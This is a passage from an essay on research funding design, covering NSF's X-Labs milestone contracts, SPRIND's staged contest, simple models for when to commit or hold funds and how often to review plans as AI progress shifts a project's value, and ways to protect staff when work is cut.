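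To redirect a team, a funder needs a contract that lets it stop the current work and lets both sides agree on new work. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to do this with "Other Transaction" contracts, which fall outside the usual federal rules for purchases and grants. NSF would sign one base contract with each team, then amend it to adjust the funding, revise milestones or begin a new phase.

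### NSF's X-Labs

NSF designed these contracts for X-Labs, which it first announced as Tech Labs in December 2025. NSF plans to spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent, full-time teams that develop new technologies for other researchers and companies to build on.

| Phase | Length | Maximum for each team | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: preparation | 9–12 months | $1.5 million | Go/no-go decision |
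| 1: main research | 24–36 months | $50 million a year | Go/no-go decision |
| 2: refinement or spin-off | Variable | Not yet set | Outside support, a new form or occasionally a Phase 3 award |

A team can therefore receive at most $1.5 million before NSF decides whether to spend up to $150 million on it. Within each phase, NSF pays for a milestone only after accepting the result. In Phase 1, "reporting milestones" give teams a regular income for quarterly reports and meetings. "Progress milestones" pay much more in total, but teams must show measurable advances, most of them technical.

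NSF expects even good teams to miss some progress milestones, and a team can qualify for Phase 2 without completing all of them. Teams can ask to renegotiate milestones when technology changes, or move to the next phase early. Before Phase 1, each team submits a small, a medium and a large budget, which shows NSF what it would lose by spending less. These budgets could also help a funder that later wants to shrink a project instead of ending it.

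The scheme holds teams to a mission but lets them change their technical approach. It also excludes technologies that already attract substantial commercial investment, which should keep out many projects that AI companies are likely to overtake.

The payment rules are harder on teams. Teams have to pay staff before they complete a milestone, and NSF doesn't intend the reporting payments to cover all the costs of a large laboratory. A team that misses a big milestone might have to lay people off, even if it missed because it tried something difficult. Teams therefore have a good reason to promise less than they could achieve, despite NSF's request for ambitious goals.

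X-Labs is also running late. NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026 (Zhang, 2025, *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams*). It didn't invite proposals on the first two topics until May, and it announced three more, including AI for physical systems, in September. On 24 November, NSF's X-Labs page still listed no selected teams. Even if the first contracts begin in December, Phase 1 probably won't start before September 2027, almost two years after the first announcement. Staging the money limits what NSF can lose, but it doesn't make the programme start sooner.

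Teams also have to believe that later tranches will arrive. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’* reports that NSF had cancelled or suspended about 1,400 grants since early 2025. A researcher who knows this may hesitate to leave a permanent job for nine months of preparation.

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, moves through its stages faster in *Next Frontier AI*, a 24-month contest to create European AI laboratories. Ten teams can each receive up to €3 million, then six up to €8 million, and finally three up to €15.5 million. SPRIND (2026) announced the ten teams in July, and they began work that month. The stages add up to about €125 million, but SPRIND commits only about €30 million at the start. The drawback is that a team could lose its funding even if its research is going well, because a fixed number of teams must leave at each stage.

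There is little evidence so far on whether these designs produce better research. In October 2026, NSF announced an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding science, and its tests might eventually provide some.

### Committing money now or holding it

A funder might prefer to hold its money until a review shows whether general models will produce the project's result. The project costs *C*, and the chance that models will produce its result is *p*. If they do, the project adds nothing. If they don't, the result is worth *V* if the project starts now and *V′* if it starts after the review.

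Holding saves *C* if models supply the result and loses *V* − *V′* if they don't. It is the better choice when:

*p* · *C* > (1 − *p*)(*V* − *V′*)

ARIA's cancelled award gives a realistic cost of £18 million. The other values are invented. If the result would be worth £30 million from an immediate start and £24 million after the delay, the rule becomes 18*p* > 6(1 − *p*), so holding is better when *p* is above 0.25.

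The threshold depends heavily on the cost of delay. If waiting reduced the value by £2 million, the funder should hold at any chance above 10%. If it reduced the value by £18 million, the threshold would be 50%. Work that AI will soon speed up tends to lose little value from a delay, but data that takes years to collect can lose a lot.

A contract the funder can stop is often better than either choice. The next table adds this option, in which the funder starts now but stops at the review, after spending £6 million, if models will supply the result. The table shows the expected value of the result minus expected spending.

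| Chance that models supply the result | Commit £18 million | Hold until the review | Start now with a right to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £9.0 million | £5.4 million | £10.2 million |
| 25% | £4.5 million | £4.5 million | £7.5 million |
| 50% | −£3.0 million | £3.0 million | £3.0 million |

On these figures, the right to stop is always worth having. But it may put off some of the best applicants, who want a job that will last. If that cut the project's value from £30 million to £27 million, full commitment would be the best choice whenever *p* was below 20%.

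#### When the review gets it wrong

So far the review always gives the right answer. Real reviewers will sometimes miss that models are about to supply the result, and sometimes cancel a project that was still needed. If *q* is the chance that they spot a real case and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, holding beats committing when:

*p* · *q* · *C* > (1 − *p*)[(*V* − *V′*) + *f*(*V′* − *C*)]

With the same invented values, the threshold rises from 25% to 33% if reviewers catch 80% of real cases and raise a false alarm in 20% of the others. If they catch only 60%, it rises to 40%. At that point the project only breaks even, because a 60% chance of a £30 million result is worth the £18 million it costs. Holding the money for such a poor review is therefore never the best choice, since the funder should commit below 40% and drop the project above it.

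The director also has to estimate *p*, which is hard when AI progress surprises even METR. It would help to get several written forecasts and check whether they all lead to the same decision. If they don't, the funder should probably release a small first tranche and decide on the rest later.

### How often to review the plan

Reviews take time away from research, but long gaps between them let more work go to waste. Say that each review costs *c* months of team output. The share of effort going into work that is no longer worthwhile starts at zero after a review and grows by *a* each month. With a review every *T* months, the reviews use up *c*/*T* of the team's output. The misdirected share rises from zero to *aT* before the next review, so it averages *aT*/2. The total share lost is:

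*c*/*T* + *aT*/2

This is smallest when its two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*)

If a review takes half a month of work and the misdirected share grows by three percentage points a month (*c* = 0.5, *a* = 0.03), the team should hold one every 5.8 months. If the share grows a quarter as fast, the best interval is 11.5 months. Because the interval depends on the square root of that growth rate, a field that changes four times as fast needs reviews only twice as often.

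| Time between reviews | Output lost with fast drift (3 points a month) | Output lost with slow drift (0.75 points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 50% |
| 3 months | 21% | 18% |
| 6 months | 17% | 11% |
| 12 months | 22% | 9% |
| 24 months | 38% | 11% |

These inputs are invented too, but the pattern is useful. With fast drift, reviewing at any interval between four and eight months loses 17–19%, so there is no need to calculate the interval precisely. The Lean FRO's six-monthly roadmaps fall within that range. Full monthly reviews would be far worse than yearly ones, but a check that takes only two working days would be worth doing about every two and a half months.

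A director can estimate the drift from what teams report at reviews. If a team says at a six-month review that it regrets about 9% of its effort since the last one, the misdirected share grew by roughly three points a month. Teams will answer honestly only if admitting wasted work doesn't put their funding at risk.

The formula's main weakness is that AI progress doesn't cause steady drift. A project may lose nothing for five months and then lose half its purpose in a week, so the plan needs reviews triggered by events as well as scheduled ones. Different parts of a programme also drift at different speeds. A tool built on current models may need a review every quarter, while a study of how people work without AI could go a year between reviews.

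The formula also assumes that each review corrects all the misdirected effort. If a review corrected only half of it, the best interval in the fast case would fall to 3.3 months, and the team would still lose 30% of its output. A funder in that position would gain more from better reviews than from more frequent ones. The formula also doesn't account for people who leave because they expect the plan to change again.

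### Useful and poor triggers

A useful trigger names a measurement, a threshold, the person who will measure it and the decision that follows. The programme on hospital software could use these:

| Trigger | How to check it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A general model can do the programme's own tasks | It correctly repairs 80% of a private set of bugs, as judged by experts | Stop training a specialised model and keep the test set |
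| A competing free tool does the job | Partner hospitals prefer it in a trial | Stop building and work on what the free tool lacks |
| A key assumption fails | Most new attacks use a route the project ignored | Reconsider the goal |

The test needs to be large enough to avoid false alarms. On a set of 100 bugs, a model with a true repair rate of 75% would reach the 80% threshold by luck about 15% of the time. Requiring the model to reach the threshold again on a fresh set would reduce that to about 2%. If the team prepared both sets in advance, the only delay would be the time it takes to run the second test.

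Some assumptions are easier for funders to check than AI capabilities are. Safeguarded AI's original argument partly depended on developers not making the most dangerous AI openly available. In 2024, ARIA could have made this a written condition for continuing with the gatekeeper plan, and outsiders could have seen when that condition failed.

A new model release is a poor trigger because companies release models every few weeks, and most don't affect a given project. A rise in METR's time horizon is a good reason to run the programme's own test early, but it can't show whether a model can repair hospital software. A missed milestone isn't a sufficient trigger either, since some ARPA-E projects recovered after several poor ratings.

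Triggers work best when they require a decision by a deadline, say within two weeks, instead of ending a project automatically. A funder should also set triggers for new opportunities. If a model becomes able to do something that was impossible when the programme began, the director could release part of the reserve to fund work that uses the new capability.

### The harms of frequent revision

Each time a funder puts money in doubt, some people start looking for other jobs. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to study how late funding affected people working on large NIH grants that the agency eventually renewed. More than a fifth of these renewals came after a funding gap of over 30 days.

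In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap made staff three percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years, and about half of those affected appear to have left the country. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were affected most, while faculty jobs were unaffected. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so a funder can't assume that a brief delay is harmless. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a technician had taken another job by the time the money came.

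Tham and colleagues studied gaps in funding, so their figures don't show the effect of reviewing a plan on time. But a laboratory whose grant had run out often didn't know whether the renewal would succeed, and a late go/no-go decision would leave staff with much the same uncertainty. Encouragingly, gaps had no measurable effect in laboratories with several of these grants. A reserve that covers salaries until a decision is made might protect staff in the same way.

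Teams also start to plan for the review, and may choose work that will look good in a demonstration in five months over work that will matter in two years. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, whose proposal for independent laboratories preceded NSF's scheme, told Zhang that constantly thinking about the next grant pushes scientists towards short-term, incremental projects.

Some reviews can therefore cover the plan without deciding funding. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Sam Rodriques recalls that he and Adam Marblestone originally recommended funding FROs for five years up front. But he also tells FROs to talk to funders regularly, even when they don't need money, because quick feedback improves the work. A programme could follow this advice by discussing the plan briefly each quarter and deciding funding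 only once a year, unless a trigger forces an earlier decision.

Directors can also cause problems by moving teams to whatever topic is attracting attention. If a team needs two months to learn and set up after every change of direction, a director who changes direction every six months wastes a third of the team's time. With 24 months left, a two-month switch is worthwhile only if the new work is at least 9% more valuable per month than the old. With six months left, it has to be at least 50% more valuable. Asking the director to write down this comparison before each change would make it harder to move teams just because a topic is fashionable.

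### Protecting teams when a part is cut

If a funder decides to cut a team's part of a programme, it should tell the team well before the money runs out. NSF plans to begin its Phase 1 selection about three months before Phase 0 ends, which could leave enough time if NSF decides quickly. In a separate contest on recovering metals from waste, NSF and its partner chose the winners seven weeks after the written deadline and made the first $1 million available a week later.

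The contract should also guarantee notice pay, because people are more likely to accept a job that might end early if they know they'll have time to find another. In the opening example, three months' notice for half the teams cost £0.75 million, less than 4% of the £20 million budget. Six months would cost £1.5 million, or 7.5%. Either is small compared with the £6 million that the director can redirect.

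Researchers' jobs shouldn't depend on proving that their work is still needed. If the funder cuts a method because a general model now does the job, it can offer the team first choice of the new work without a full application. If the project ended early because the field changed, and not because the team failed, the public announcement should say so, since the researchers will need to explain the early ending to their next employer.

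The team should spend some of the notice period finishing what others can use, such as test sets, documentation and an account of what didn't work. Before cutting a part of the programme, the director also needs to find out who depends on it. ARIA's tooling teams, for example, depended on the cancelled machine-learning team for maintenance. A small sum from the reserve could pay for such maintenance until someone else takes it over.
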